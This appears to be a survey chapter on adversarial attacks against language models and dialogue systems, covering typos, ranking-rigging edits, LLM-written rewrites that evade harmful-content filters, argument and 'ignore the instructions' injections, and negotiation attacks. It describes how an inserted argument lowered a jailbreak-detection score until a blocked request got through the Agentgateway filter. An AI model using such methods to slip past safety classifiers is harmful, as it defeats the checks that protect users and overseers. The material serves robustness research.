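In July 2026, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals reported intent classification results for 41 open models with up to 9 billion parameters, again without frontier models, in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*. A single word can decide the answer in this task, which a voice assistant performs when it recognises "Set an alarm for 7am" as a request to set an alarm before acting on it.

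They altered 500 requests from MASSIVE, a dataset with 60 possible intents and about seven words per request. The figures below cover the 28 models that classified more than 30% of the unaltered requests correctly.

| Change to the request | Drop in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Typos | 1.3 to 25.9, depending on the model |
| Swapping neighbouring words | 2.2 on average, at most 6.4 |
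| Removing punctuation | −0.24 on average (a slight gain), from −1.9 to 0.8 |
| Converting to lowercase | 0.0 for every model |

An exact zero for all 28 models suggests that the requests were already in lowercase. If so, the lowercase test changed nothing and provides little evidence about robustness.

Accuracy on clean requests did not predict resistance to typos. Subtracting the losses shows how this affects the choice of a model.

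| Model | Accuracy, clean | Loss from typos | Accuracy with typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8% | 11.7 | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.2% | 6.9 | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4% | 1.3 | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.8% | 25.9 | 25.9% |

With typos, Qwen2 loses its lead of more than nine points and falls one point behind. That deficit is only five requests, and Ganesh and colleagues made just one random set of typos, so another set could reverse the order. The DeepSeek model normally reasons before it answers, so the limit of 20 output tokens may have cut off some of its answers.

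Any output that did not match a valid label counted as wrong, so these losses can include failures of format as well as understanding. The effect of format can be large. In *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) added a space after "Answer:" in commonsense multiple-choice questions, and accuracy fell from 62.1% to 34.3% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 43.0% to zero for Gemma 3 1B.

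Guessing would score above zero, so Gemma was probably writing something the scorer didn't recognise. When Yao and colleagues restricted the output to the permitted answers and listed those answers in the prompt, Gemma's accuracy recovered to just over 40% and Llama's to 56.1%. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from the form of the answers.

### Edits that harm one model

The typos in these tests were random, whereas an attacker would search for the most harmful edits.

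In an October 2025 experiment on the MMLU knowledge test, Dubrovsky and colleagues tried to lower one model's score without lowering its competitors' scores, which someone could do to rig a ranking of models. They searched for perturbations using the target model's probability for each answer. The table gives losses in percentage points, before they applied any rule to protect the other models.

| Target | Accuracy before | Target's loss, BAE | Others' average loss, BAE | Target's loss, DeepWordBug | Others' average loss, DeepWordBug |
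|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 74% | 22 | 8.5 | 15 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 16 | 5.5 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 59% | 12 | 5.5 | 12 | 3 |

Dubrovsky and colleagues say the gaps between target and other models rarely exceed 5 points, but the gaps in these figures are 6.5 to 13.5 points, so the attacks were already fairly selective. BAE's word changes moved Qwen2 from first place to second, at 52%, one point ahead of Mistral.

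When the researchers accepted only edits that fooled the target model and no others, attacking Mistral with BAE lowered its score by 13 points, while Qwen2's score did not fall and Llama's rose by 2. The rule partly guarantees this result. Some other results under this rule cover only chemistry questions, and most of those compare the chemistry score with the original score on all subjects, so the reported losses are unreliable.

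They also trained a language model to paraphrase questions, rewarding paraphrases that misled only the target. This method requires access to the target's answers but not its probabilities. After the paraphrasing model had two rounds of training on pairs of good and bad paraphrases, its rewordings lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 81% to 72%, Mistral's by 1 point and Llama 3.1's by 4.

A model able to answer the question could still have been marked wrong, because some edits changed the cue "Answer:" to "note" and the scorer accepted only a single output token containing a valid letter. The study did not include frontier models.

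### Letting a language model write the attack

A language model can also rewrite a whole message to get it past a filter. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, built such an attack, Dynamic Deceptor, which needs only the target's label. It assigns language models four jobs:

1. Explain why the target classified the text as it did.
2. Turn the explanation into instructions for changing the text.
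3. Rewrite the text according to the instructions.
4. Score how closely the result matches the original in meaning.

If the target still gives the correct label or the similarity is too low, the attack tries again using this feedback, up to eight times. In November 2025, Sultana and colleagues reported these success rates on harmful texts that the target had classified correctly.

| Texts | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
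|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 63.5% |
| Hate speech | 96.8% | 98.9% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 86.0% |
| False news statements | 65.5% | 100.0% |

PromptAttack, a 2023 method that prompts a language model to produce typos, synonyms or paraphrases, succeeded on at most 1.2% of the same texts. It uses fixed instructions instead of adapting them to the target's answers. This low rate suggests that minor edits made without a search rarely mislead these models. However, GPT-4o was more than a year old at the time of the study, which did not include newer frontier models.

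The high success rates of Dynamic Deceptor are harder to interpret because a language model, not a person, judged whether the meaning had survived. When Sultana and colleagues read some of the results, they found that hateful and toxic texts had become less aggressive, and a filter is right to pass a comment that is no longer hateful. Spam often had a placeholder instead of a link or phone number, and some false news statements contained invented scenarios.

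The same problem affects the transfer results, in which all the successful hate speech examples also fooled a separate classifier. The two systems may share a weakness, but the comments may also have lost their hostility, in which case any good filter would pass them.

### Arguments in place of small edits

In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked jev-1.13.0, a TypeSafe model that makes decisions but does not chat. It reads a text and a question, then returns a probability, one of several options or a level on a scale. The researchers removed altered inputs whose correct answer had changed.

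In most of the attacks, a language model proposed 24 edits at a time and used Jev's responses to improve the next set. Other language models then checked whether the original answer was still correct, and 5,586 of 7,802 altered inputs passed. For one attack, which added wrong options that closely resembled the right one, the check reduced the success rate from 38.4% to 8.3%.

The table shows how often the remaining inputs turned a correct decision into a wrong one. The last column covers eight open decision models, which were tested on the inputs made for Jev, with no new search for each model.

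| Change | Jev | Eight open models |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of a sentence | 8.0% | 5.3% to 13.6% |
| Synonyms | 9.1% | 3.2% to 10.4% |
| Character edits | 24.1% | 6.7% to 12.7% |
| Somebody's opinion about the answer | 57.5% | 53.8% to 90.8% |
| Flawed argument for a wrong answer | 77.2% | 55.0% to 96.0% |
| Command to ignore the instructions | 92.0% | 52.8% to 89.7% |

Sending Jev the same unaltered input again produced a wrong decision only 0.17% of the time, so chance explains almost none of this.

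In one example, a customer asked how many disposable virtual cards they could make per day. Jev correctly chose "limit" and kept that answer after character edits, synonym swaps and a paraphrase. When the attacker added an argument that the direct answer must be the account balance, Jev chose "balance" with at least 96% confidence.

Hu and colleagues conclude that small edits have little effect on Jev, which is fair for synonyms and paraphrases, but character edits succeeded almost one time in four. Successful character edits took a median of 578 queries, compared with 24 for successful arguments, opinions and commands.

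Jev's resistance to synonyms doesn't prove that newer models have overcome the weakness TextFooler exploited. When TextFooler was tightly limited in how much it could change a text's meaning, it succeeded against BERT on only 5% to 15% of texts, so Jev's 9.1% may be due as much to the stricter check as to the newer model. The tasks also differ, and a fair comparison would require running the same attack on both models.

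The benchmark directly measures how much searching raises an attack's success rate. In a sample of 465 pairs of question and attack method, the language model's first proposal succeeded 13.1% of the time and the full search 43.2%. For character edits, synonyms and paraphrases together, the first proposal succeeded 0.8% of the time. A test with one random or unguided edit per text would therefore have missed most of Jev's weakness to small edits.

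A flawed argument added to a text leaves the correct answer unchanged, but it is not a perturbation in the usual sense because it introduces a new claim. Spelling correction and lists of synonyms do not protect against it, and a filter that looks for commands would probably miss it because it contains none.

These results are limited because 586 of the 862 reference labels came from Jev's stable answers, although three language model agents agreed with nearly all of those 586. Jev is also too specialised to show how a frontier chat model would respond to the same arguments.

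Jev's mistakes can still affect a chat model that relies on it as a filter. Agentgateway, a program that passes users' requests to language models, can use Jev to score each request for attempts to make a model drop its rules. It blocks requests that score 2 or more on a scale from 0 to 3. Hu and colleagues took a well-known request of this kind, which scored 2.5, and inserted an argument that the request only asked for a certain answer format. The average score fell to 1.8, and the request got through in all three trials. It went to a test server that returned a fixed reply, so the experiment did not test whether a language model would have complied.

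## Altered utterances in recorded dialogues

In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) changed the wording of recorded conversations to see how dialogue models react. In this static attack, the model read the altered text and wrote one reply, which the researchers compared with the recorded one.

### Over-sensitive and over-stable models

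If a customer says "I'd like some coffee" instead of "I want some coffee", a dialogue model should give much the same reply, but "I don't want some coffee" should get a different one. A model is over-sensitive if the first change alters its reply substantially, and over-stable if the second does not. Attacks that preserve meaning, like most of those on classifiers, can reveal only over-sensitivity.

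Niu and Bansal tested both with the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, a million two-person chats about problems with the Ubuntu operating system. They scored the technical verbs in each reply, such as "install" (activity F1), and the technical nouns, such as "root" (entity F1). Precision is the share of the model's terms that also occur in the recorded reply, and recall is the share of the recorded reply's terms that the model used:

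F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the model's reply has three technical verbs and the recorded reply has two, with one in common, then precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4, or 40 on a scale of 100.

One of the target models was VHRED, a recurrent network that encodes each turn and then the sequence of turns. The researchers made changes throughout each conversation and chose them without using the model's output.

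| Change | Example | Activity F1 | Entity F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.94 | 3.52 |
| *Reply should stay the same* | | | |
| Swapped neighbouring words | "want you to go" → "want to you go" | 6.10 | 3.42 |
| Dropped function words | "ate the carrot" → "ate carrot" | 5.49 | 3.44 |
| Paraphrases from a list | "bought a bike" → "purchased a bicycle" | 5.38 | 3.18 |
| Paraphrases from a neural network | "How old are you" → "What's your age" | 4.25 | 2.48 |
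| Grammar errors | "how to install it" → "how to installs it" | 5.60 | 3.09 |
| *Reply should change* | | | |
| Negation | "reinstall grub" → "don't reinstall grub" | 6.06 | 3.42 |
| Antonyms | "install Ubuntu" → "uninstall Ubuntu" | 5.85 | 3.56 |

Even the scores on unaltered text are very low, partly because a support question has many good answers, so a useful reply may share no technical verb with the recorded one. VHRED was also a weak model by current standards.

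Word swaps did no harm, but the network's paraphrases cut activity F1 by 28%. Some of that loss was probably justified, because some paraphrases left out important information and a good model might well reply differently to them. One changed "download latest compat-wireless and compile" to "download latest and compile", which no longer names the package. People rated the paraphrases only 3.26 out of 5.

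In the negation tests, VHRED could give the same reply to opposite suggestions. It replied, "I have a Windows XP partition, and I want to install Ubuntu on it," whether the other person had suggested reinstalling grub (the program that starts the operating system) or not reinstalling it.

A reply can change without gaining or losing a matching term, so an unchanged F1 score doesn't prove that the replies stayed the same. Niu and Bansal therefore also measured how similar the replies were before and after each change to the input. The similarity was 0.69 for negation and 0.71 for word swaps. VHRED's replies changed after a negation, but only about as much as after a harmless swap.

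### Training for both faults

To reduce over-sensitivity, Niu and Bansal trained VHRED on altered conversations paired with the original human replies. Training on the network's paraphrases raised activity F1 on paraphrased conversations from 4.25 to 5.89. Training on all five harmless changes together also raised the score on unaltered conversations, from 5.94 to 6.74. In 100 comparisons of replies to unaltered conversations, people preferred this model's reply 49 times and the original model's 28 times.

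A higher F1 did not always mean that people preferred a model's replies. Training on paraphrases from a list raised activity F1 to 6.32, but people preferred that model's replies 37 times and the original model's 41 times.

Over-stability needs a different method, because the recorded reply is now the wrong one. The researchers added a penalty for finding the same reply almost as likely after the altered conversation as after the original:

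penalty = max(0, 0.1 + log P(reply | altered) − log P(reply | original))

If the two log probabilities are −20.05 and −20, the penalty is 0.05, and it drops to zero once the gap reaches 0.1. With this training, activity F1 on negated conversations fell from 6.06 to 5.01. The lower score is an improvement here because the replies became less like the recorded ones.

However, the penalty only discourages the old reply and gives the model no example of a better one. In the grub conversation, the retrained model gave a different reply, but not a sensible one. It wrote "I don't know how to do that" twice in one sentence.

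### A model that barely used the words

None of the changes that had worked on the Ubuntu models had any effect on DynoNet, a model for a task called CoCoA. In this task, two bots each have a private list and must find the one entry that appears on both. At each turn, a bot either writes a message or selects an entry as its guess. The other bot sees the guess, and both may keep guessing.

To find out why DynoNet was so stable, Niu and Bansal made much larger changes to the messages.

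| Messages | Task completed | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94% | 16.1 |
| Random words | 82% | 22.9 |
| Random words, but names of entities kept | 95% | 17.2 |
| Normal words, but misleading names | 77% | 24.1 |

The bots usually succeeded even when they exchanged only random words, because they could still learn from each other's guesses. Keeping the names of entities, such as schools and companies, restored normal performance. DynoNet had withstood the earlier changes because it barely used the words around the names. It would have appeared highly robust if tested only with harmless changes.

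This test, unlike the Ubuntu test, was a live conversation between two bots. The changes followed fixed rules and did not adapt to the replies. The bots could recover from a confusing message in later turns and often did, although they needed about seven more turns when the words were random.

### Changing only the newest message

An attacker in a real chat usually can't rewrite earlier messages, so the DGSlow attack changes only the current one (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023, *White-Box Multi-Objective Adversarial Attack on Dialogue Generation*).

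The unchanged history makes the attack harder because the edit affects only a small part of the model's input. If the history has six 12-word messages and the current message also has 12 words, changing five words in the current message alters 42% of that message but only 6% of the input. Some words influence the reply more than others, but the model can often recover the damaged message's topic from earlier turns.

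DGSlow tries to make the dataset's reference reply less likely and the model's own reply longer. Li and colleagues chose the second objective because they observed that longer replies tended to be less relevant. A model ends its reply by producing a special end token, so DGSlow looks for changes that make this token less likely at every position.

The two objectives can conflict. DGSlow computes a gradient for each and looks for a weighting at which no small change would help one objective without harming the other. It then searches for replacements in rounds:

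1. Use the combined gradient to rank the words in the message.
2. Hide a highly ranked word, let BERT suggest 50 replacements, and remove antonyms.
3. Reject altered messages that fail a grammar check or whose similarity to the original is not above 0.7.
4. Run the dialogue model on the remaining messages and keep two.

After at most five rounds, no more than five words have changed. To compare candidates, DGSlow uses the score

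fitness = length of the reply / sum of the probabilities of the reference reply's tokens

For example, a message that produces a 30-token reply and leaves the sum at 4.0 has a fitness of 7.5. One that produces a 24-token reply but lowers the sum to 3.0 has a fitness of 8.0, so it ranks higher.

Li and colleagues call the search adaptive because it can switch from picking the fittest candidates to picking at random, which helps it escape dead ends. In round t of T, it picks at random if

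(t − 1) / (T − 1) × e^(q − 1) > 0.5

where q is the candidates' average similarity to the original message. With the published settings, however, the switch always comes at the same time. In the third of five rounds, the left side can't exceed 0.5. By the fourth, it is at least 0.75 × e^(−0.3) ≈ 0.56, because every surviving candidate has a similarity above 0.7. The search is therefore always greedy for three rounds and random for two. Against BART, one of the target models, this raised the success rate over a purely greedy search by between 0.04 and 2.7 percentage points.

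### What counted as success

The main target was DialoGPT, a dialogue model trained on Reddit conversations. These are results on Blended Skill Talk, a dataset of casual chats.

| Attack | Success rate | Average reply length, in tokens | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 16.1 | 14.5 |
| HotFlip | 30.36% | 16.1 | 14.1 |
| NMTSloth, which aims only for length | 55.36% | 22.2 | 13.2 |
| DGSlow | 71.43% | 25.5 | 9.1 |

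The success rates for all six attacks in this test correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 56, so DGSlow probably succeeded in 40 cases, NMTSloth in 31 and HotFlip in 17. This was DGSlow's largest lead over NMTSloth. In the other 11 combinations of model and dataset, the lead ranged from 0.9 to 11.5 points, which suggests that lengthening the reply accounts for much of DGSlow's success.

The comparison with NMTSloth has another problem. On the PersonaChat dataset, NMTSloth reportedly succeeded in 95.69% of attacks on BART, yet its altered messages had an average similarity of only 0.58. The two figures can't both be right if every success required a similarity above 0.7.

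An attack counted as successful if the reply's average score on BLEU and two similar measures fell at all. On Blended Skill Talk, DGSlow lowered DialoGPT's average only from 19.3 to 16.3. Extra words can lower these scores even when the words are relevant. *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, a 2017 paper that tested dialogue models on misspellings and paraphrases, had warned that scoring replies by their likelihood may overlook replies with a similar meaning.

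Some of the successful attacks caused real failures in the model's replies. After DGSlow altered a message about a family of tall people who eat fish, DialoGPT wrote, "My parents are over meaning feet." In another case, the attack changed "Sear it with some rosemary" to "Cook it with little rosemary" in a message about salmon. DialoGPT had originally replied that it was "not a big fish fan", but after the change it called the dish wonderful, asked about side dishes and suggested asparagus. The new reply is longer, but most people would probably prefer it.

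Li and colleagues report no human ratings of whether the altered messages kept their meaning. Their similarity threshold of 0.7 is much looser than the 0.98 that Morris and colleagues chose after consulting human judges, although the two scores may not be directly comparable.

The altered messages also transferred between models. On EmpatheticDialogues, a dataset of conversations about emotional situations, 47% to 67% of those made for one model succeeded on another. But a random edit could also lower the score slightly, and the experiment did not measure how often this happened. HotFlip succeeded in 38% to 67% of cases on the same dataset when applied directly to the three models, so the transfer rates may be largely due to the low threshold for success.

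The models had only 60 million to 139 million parameters. Llama 2-Chat 7B, which Charmer attacked, is about 60 times as large as this version of DialoGPT. A larger model is not necessarily robust, though. *DialAug* (2022) describes one with about ten times as many parameters as its competitors that was still vulnerable to random changes in the conversation.

### When the history protects a model

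*Utterance-level Dialogue Understanding* (Ghosal, Majumder and colleagues, 2020) gives more direct evidence of dilution. It compares a classifier that read only the turn it had to label with one that also read the rest of the conversation. Both were trained to label single turns by emotion, purpose or persuasion strategy. The researchers then replaced or misspelled three or four words in the target turn and left the other turns unchanged.

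The table shows the losses in F1, in points.

| Task | Replaced words, turn only | Replaced words, whole conversation | Misspelled words, turn only | Misspelled words, whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, acted scenes | 11.9 | 3.8 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Emotion, everyday dialogue | 14.9 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 10.7 |
| Type of turn, such as question | 8.3 | 4.2 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| Intent, such as booking a train | 14.3 | 2.4 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
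| Persuader's strategy | 11.6 | 6.0 | 11.5 | 5.8 |
| Other person's response | 6.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 6.1 |

The classifier that read the whole conversation lost less performance in 11 of 12 comparisons, sometimes much less. However, it also read the turns after the target, which a chatbot can't do in a live chat, so the protection there may be weaker.

Performance also depends on the surrounding turns. On the acted scenes, misspellings in the target turn lowered F1 from 61.9 to 53.9. Misspelling the ten turns on either side instead lowered it to 54.2, and misspelling both lowered it to 40.2.

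The classifier mostly used the emotional tone of nearby turns. Ghosal and colleagues replaced the surrounding turns with turns from unrelated conversations. The score on the acted scenes fell only to 59.9 when the new turns had the same emotions as the old ones, but fell to 38.9 when they had different emotions. Like DynoNet, the classifier could look robust to rewording because it ignored most of the words' meaning.

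*Calling the Bluff* (2026) describes a detector of harmful conversations in Chinese. On 500 recorded examples, replacing half the content words with their spelling in Latin letters lowered the detector's F1 by only 0.0014 on a scale from 0 to 1, and TextFooler succeeded in only 6% of attacks. The conversation history may have helped the detector resist these attacks, but the test did not compare it with a version that read only one turn, so other features of the model could explain the result.

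### When the answer depends on several turns

Dialogue history reduces the effect of an edit only if the other turns contain similar information. If one person asks, "Do you still have the boat?" and the other answers, "Sold it in March," neither turn alone shows that the second person sold a boat, so corrupting the word "boat" could make the answer useless.

Conversation entailment is the task of deciding whether a statement, such as "The second person sold a boat", follows from a conversation. According to *SAUCE* (2026), a dataset from 2009 pairs such statements with excerpts from recorded telephone conversations. All the annotators agreed on only half of the statements, and some statements follow only from the conversation as a whole.

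These disagreements make attacks hard to evaluate. If people cannot agree whether a statement follows from the original conversation, a changed answer after a synonym swap does not prove that the model made a mistake. A fair test would use only the statements that all annotators agreed on and have people check the altered conversations again. It would also give the model every turn that the answer depends on, since a short excerpt could make a correct statement look unsupported.

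### Changing what the user wants

The right answer is easier to define in a booking system. A dialogue state tracker reads the conversation and records the user's wishes as pairs, such as "food: British" and "booking time: 18:00". The usual measure, joint goal accuracy, counts a turn as correct only if every pair is right, so a tracker that gets the food and time right but misses the number of guests scores zero for that turn.

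*CoCo* (Li, Yavuz and colleagues, 2020) replaces the last user turn of a recorded conversation with one that expresses different wishes. Each wish is stored as a slot (the kind of wish) paired with a value, and the method first drops, changes or adds pairs. A language model then writes a message that expresses the new list and fits the system's previous turn. Two filters remove messages that omit a required value or mention an extra slot. Because CoCo also updates the correct answer, the test penalises a tracker that keeps its old answer.

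CoCo generates plausible requests that are rare in the training data, such as asking for a Chinese restaurant and a table for eight in the same message, rather than searching for a tracker's weaknesses. In MultiWOZ, the dataset used for the test, only about 2% of user turns that give the number of restaurant guests also mention the type of food.

Even so, the new messages lowered accuracy far more than paraphrases did. Translating the user's words into German and back reduced three trackers' accuracy by at most 2 points. The most unusual combinations, together with values from outside the dataset, lowered the accuracy of a tracker called TRADE from 49.4% to 18.6%.

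The loss is even larger on the turns that CoCo could alter. CoCo did not change turns in which the user expresses no new wish, and TRADE's correct answers on those turns contribute 13.8 points to its overall accuracy. The contribution from the remaining turns therefore fell from 35.6 points to 4.8, a loss of 87%.

Faulty messages probably explain little of this. In a sample of 100 turns, human judges found that 96% of the messages with rare combinations expressed exactly the intended wishes, compared with 85% of the original human messages. They rated 82% of the new messages as human-like, against 87% of the originals.

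Memorisation is a more likely cause. For example, over 98% of the hotel names in MultiWOZ's test set also occur in its training set, so a tracker could do well in the ordinary test without learning to handle new names. Retraining another tracker, TripPy, on CoCo's messages, with different values from those in the test, raised its accuracy from 35.5% to 56.2% on the rare combinations and from 61.3% to 62.6% on the original test.

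The loss from paraphrases was no longer small when the rewording was more extensive. In *Know Thy Strengths*, Cho, Sankar and colleagues (2021) used paraphrases that replaced 74% of the words, and human judges found more than 97% of the paraphrases appropriate. They counted a tracker as correct on a turn only if it was right both before and after the change. This reveals errors that a comparison of average scores can hide. For example, a tracker could get 60 of 100 turns right before the change and 60 right afterwards, leaving its average unchanged, with only 40 turns right both times.

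| Test | TripPy, which mostly copies values from the text | BART-DST, which writes them itself |
|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 62.3% | 52.5% |
| Right before and after paraphrasing | 36.2% | 43.0% |
| Right before and after adding hesitations and self-corrections | 27.7% | 36.5% |
| Right before and after scrambling names | 16.5% | 9.8% |

TripPy did better than BART-DST on the original messages but much worse on paraphrases of them. If the figures cover the same turns, paraphrasing made TripPy fail on 42% of the turns it had originally got right, compared with 18% for BART-DST. BART-DST had more trouble with scrambled names such as "mbadgceir" for "Cambridge", perhaps because it had to spell out an unfamiliar string instead of copying it. Neither result came from an attacker searching for harmful wording, so such an attacker could probably do more damage.

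### What a replay cannot show

Replaying a recorded dialogue makes it easy to isolate the effect of an edit, but it models conversation poorly because the other speaker's messages are fixed. After DialoGPT wrote about parents "over meaning feet", a person would probably have asked what it meant, but the next recorded message moves on to salmon. The test therefore can't show whether the model would have corrected itself or become more confused.

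Niu and Bansal worried that a small early mistake could lead to larger misunderstandings later. They could measure this in their live CoCoA test, which counted completed tasks, but not in their Ubuntu test, which scored single replies.

Changing an early turn can also make the transcript contradict itself, which makes the model's response hard to interpret. Suppose a user asks how to install a program, and the tester changes "install" to "uninstall". The recorded helper still explains the installation, and the user still thanks them for it. If the model then writes about installing the program, it may be ignoring the altered word or following the later turns that contradict it. CoCo avoids this problem by changing only the last user turn, so it can't test how a changed request affects the rest of the conversation.

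The success rate for single replies is therefore a poor guide to the outcome of a whole conversation. Suppose each attacked reply has an independent 20% chance of being bad. An attacker who needs only one bad reply in eight turns succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 83%. If the attacker needs three bad replies in three turns, the probability is 0.2³ = 0.8%. In practice the chances would not be independent, because one bad reply can affect the next.

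Replaying a recorded dialogue also limits the attacker unrealistically. DGSlow can try many versions of one message, but it cannot change the earlier turns, whereas an attacker in a live conversation would have written half of them.

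## A negotiation agent facing an adversarial opponent

In a static attack, the attacker needs only one good altered text. If B(x) is the set of allowed changes to an original text x, the attacker looks for

the x′ in B(x) that most increases the model's error

In a live conversation, the attacker can't settle on a third message before reading the reply to the second. The attacker therefore needs a policy, a rule π that gives the next message for every possible history:

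next message = π(history)

new history = history + next message + the model's reply

The best policy is the one with the best average outcome at the end of the conversation, even if some of its replies look unpromising.

Policies far outnumber fixed scripts. Suppose the attacker can choose from 10 messages at each turn and the model from 10 replies. There are 10³ = 1,000 ways to script three messages in advance. A policy specifies an opening message, a second message for each of the 10 possible replies, and a third for each of the 100 possible pairs of replies. That makes 111 choices with 10 options each, or 10¹¹¹ possible policies. The attacker can't try them all, so it has to learn a good one.

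Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adversarial Policies* that the problem is simpler if the target model's weights stay fixed. The attacker can then treat the model as part of the environment and learn by ordinary reinforcement learning, without seeing the weights. They tested this on simulated robots, including in a game where a runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of the games, while one trained against this particular runner won 86%. Instead of standing up, it lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over.

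When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the games. The blocker had therefore won by influencing what the runner saw, not by physically getting in its way. Similarly, an opponent in a negotiation can't edit the target model's input directly but can influence it by choosing what to say.

### Timing and limits

A classifier returns a label after every query, but a negotiation has a result only at the end. If the attacker wins, it is hard to tell which message was responsible, and it may have been an early one. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) reports a bargaining experiment in which the final agreements between language models depended heavily on the opening offers.

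The attacker also has to look beyond the next reply. Suppose one message gets a seller to lower the price to 50 at once, after which the seller refuses to go lower. Another gets the price down only to 52, but leads to 45 two turns later. An attacker who judges each message by the next reply will send the first and can't take it back.

Timing adds another choice. Over L steps, an attacker who decides at each step whether to act has 2ᴸ possible schedules. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied this choice with agents that play Atari games. Their attack altered the screen image only at critical moments, which they recognised by the gap

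c = probability of the agent's favourite action − probability of its least favourite action

In Pong, the gap is small while the ball is far away, because the agent's moves hardly matter then, and large just before the ball arrives. Lin and colleagues attacked only when c exceeded a threshold, which lowered the agents' scores as much as attacking at every step did, with a quarter as many attacks. The comparable moment in a negotiation might be just before the target decides whether to accept an offer.

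These experiments use two kinds of limit. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) defines a set of allowed changes for each step, and the attacker may use it at every step. Lin and colleagues instead cap the number of attacked steps in the whole game. For a conversation, the two limits would be

words changed in each message ≤ k

number of changed messages ≤ Γ

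With k = 2 and no cap on how many messages can be altered, an attacker who writes ten messages can change 20 words. If Γ = 3, the attacker can change only 6 words and has to save those changes for the messages where they do the most harm.

Reinforcement learning can also search for the most damaging attack within a per-step limit. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) trains an attacker that loses a point whenever the agent gains one. In theory, the best such attacker drives the agent to its worst possible performance under that limit, but a trained network may only come close to that result.

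Both limits count changes to an original text, but a new message in a conversation has no original. One solution is to have an ordinary negotiator write the message first, then count the changes the attacker makes to it.

### The item-division game

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) built an agent that negotiates over a set of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each side has its own private values for the items, which add up to 10. The two sides chat until one ends the conversation, and then each separately states who gets what. If the statements agree, each side scores the value of its items; otherwise both score zero.

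The agent is a recurrent network with a speaking module, which generates the messages, and a decision module, which processes the whole conversation and outputs the division. Lewis and colleagues first trained it to imitate people in 5,808 recorded negotiations. This supervised agent was too willing to compromise, so they used reinforcement learning to train a second version, which practiced negotiating against a fixed copy of the first.

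Cheng, Wei and Hsieh (2019), in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Dialogue Systems*, built adversarial opponents for both versions. They measured success by the attacker's advantage:

advantage = attacker's score − target's score

This ranges from −10 to 10. They also changed the rules so that the attacker always received whatever the target did not claim. The two statements could therefore never conflict, and every negotiation ended in a deal.

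### An opponent trained on the outcome

The black-box opponent learned by reinforcement learning from complete negotiations, using only the target's messages and final decision. After each negotiation, every word the opponent had written received credit for the result:

credit for word t = γ^(T − t) × (advantage − average advantage so far)

Here T is the length of the conversation and γ is 0.95, so later words get more credit. If the advantage is 7 and the average so far is 2, the last word gets 5 and a word 20 words earlier gets 0.95²⁰ × 5 ≈ 1.8. This handles delay crudely, because an opening demand that decided the negotiation would get less credit than the closing words.

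Rewarding the advantage also makes the opponent more hostile than a selfish negotiator. A deal in which both sides score 6 has an advantage of 0, while one in which the opponent scores 5 and the target scores 1 has an advantage of 4. A selfish negotiator would prefer the first deal, but this opponent would prefer the second.

In one printed negotiation against the reinforcement-learning agent, the items had these values.

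| Item | Number | Value to attacker | Value to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Hat | 4 | 1 each | 1 each |
| Ball | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The attacker opened by asking for the hats and two balls, although there was only one ball. The target replied that it needed the balls and the hat. The attacker then wrote "take book you get rest". Most readers would probably understand this as an offer to take the book and leave the target everything else, which was worth 8 to the target. The target agreed, and the attacker ended the conversation. But the target then claimed only the book, scoring 2, and the attacker received the hats and the ball, scoring 9.

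Under the new rules, the target's misunderstanding gave the attacker a seven-point lead. In the original game, the two sides had to state the same division to score, so if the attacker had claimed the book, as its own message suggested, both would have scored zero.

An attacker with the target's weights can run its own copy of the decision module to predict the target's claim, so it could often match that claim even under the original rules. A black-box attacker would have to guess. The rule change therefore probably inflates the learned opponent's results more than those of the white-box attacks.

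### Replacing two words in a message

In the white-box attacks, an ordinary speaking module writes the attacker's message, and the attacker then replaces two of its words. The reactive attack looks for replacements that meet two conditions:

1. The target's most likely next output is the marker that ends the conversation.
2. The target's decision module then prefers a division in which the attacker scores more than the target.

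To measure progress on the second condition, the attack compares the decision module's score for its original choice with its score for the best division that favours the attacker:

loss = score of the original choice − score of the best division for the attacker

Suppose these scores are 4.0 and 2.5, so the loss is 1.5. If a replacement changes them to 3.0 and 3.6, the loss is −0.6 and the target will choose the attacker's division. Once the loss is far enough below zero, lowering it further no longer improves the attack's objective.

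The attack chooses which word to replace by swapping each word in turn for an empty placeholder and selecting the one whose removal gives the lowest loss. It then tries every word in the vocabulary in that position and keeps the best one that would make the target end the conversation. It repeats this process once to replace a second word.

In the preemptive attack, the attacker tries to make the target lower its demands in its next reply, then ends the conversation. This is harder because the target writes a whole message before the decision. The target also picks its words partly at random, so its reply may differ from the one the attacker planned for.

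Both attacks start at a fixed turn, normally after two ordinary turns. A combined attack has no fixed starting turn. At each turn, the attacker tries the reactive attack, then the preemptive one. If neither would succeed, the attacker sends the unaltered message and tries again at the next turn, which Cheng and colleagues call a delayed attack.

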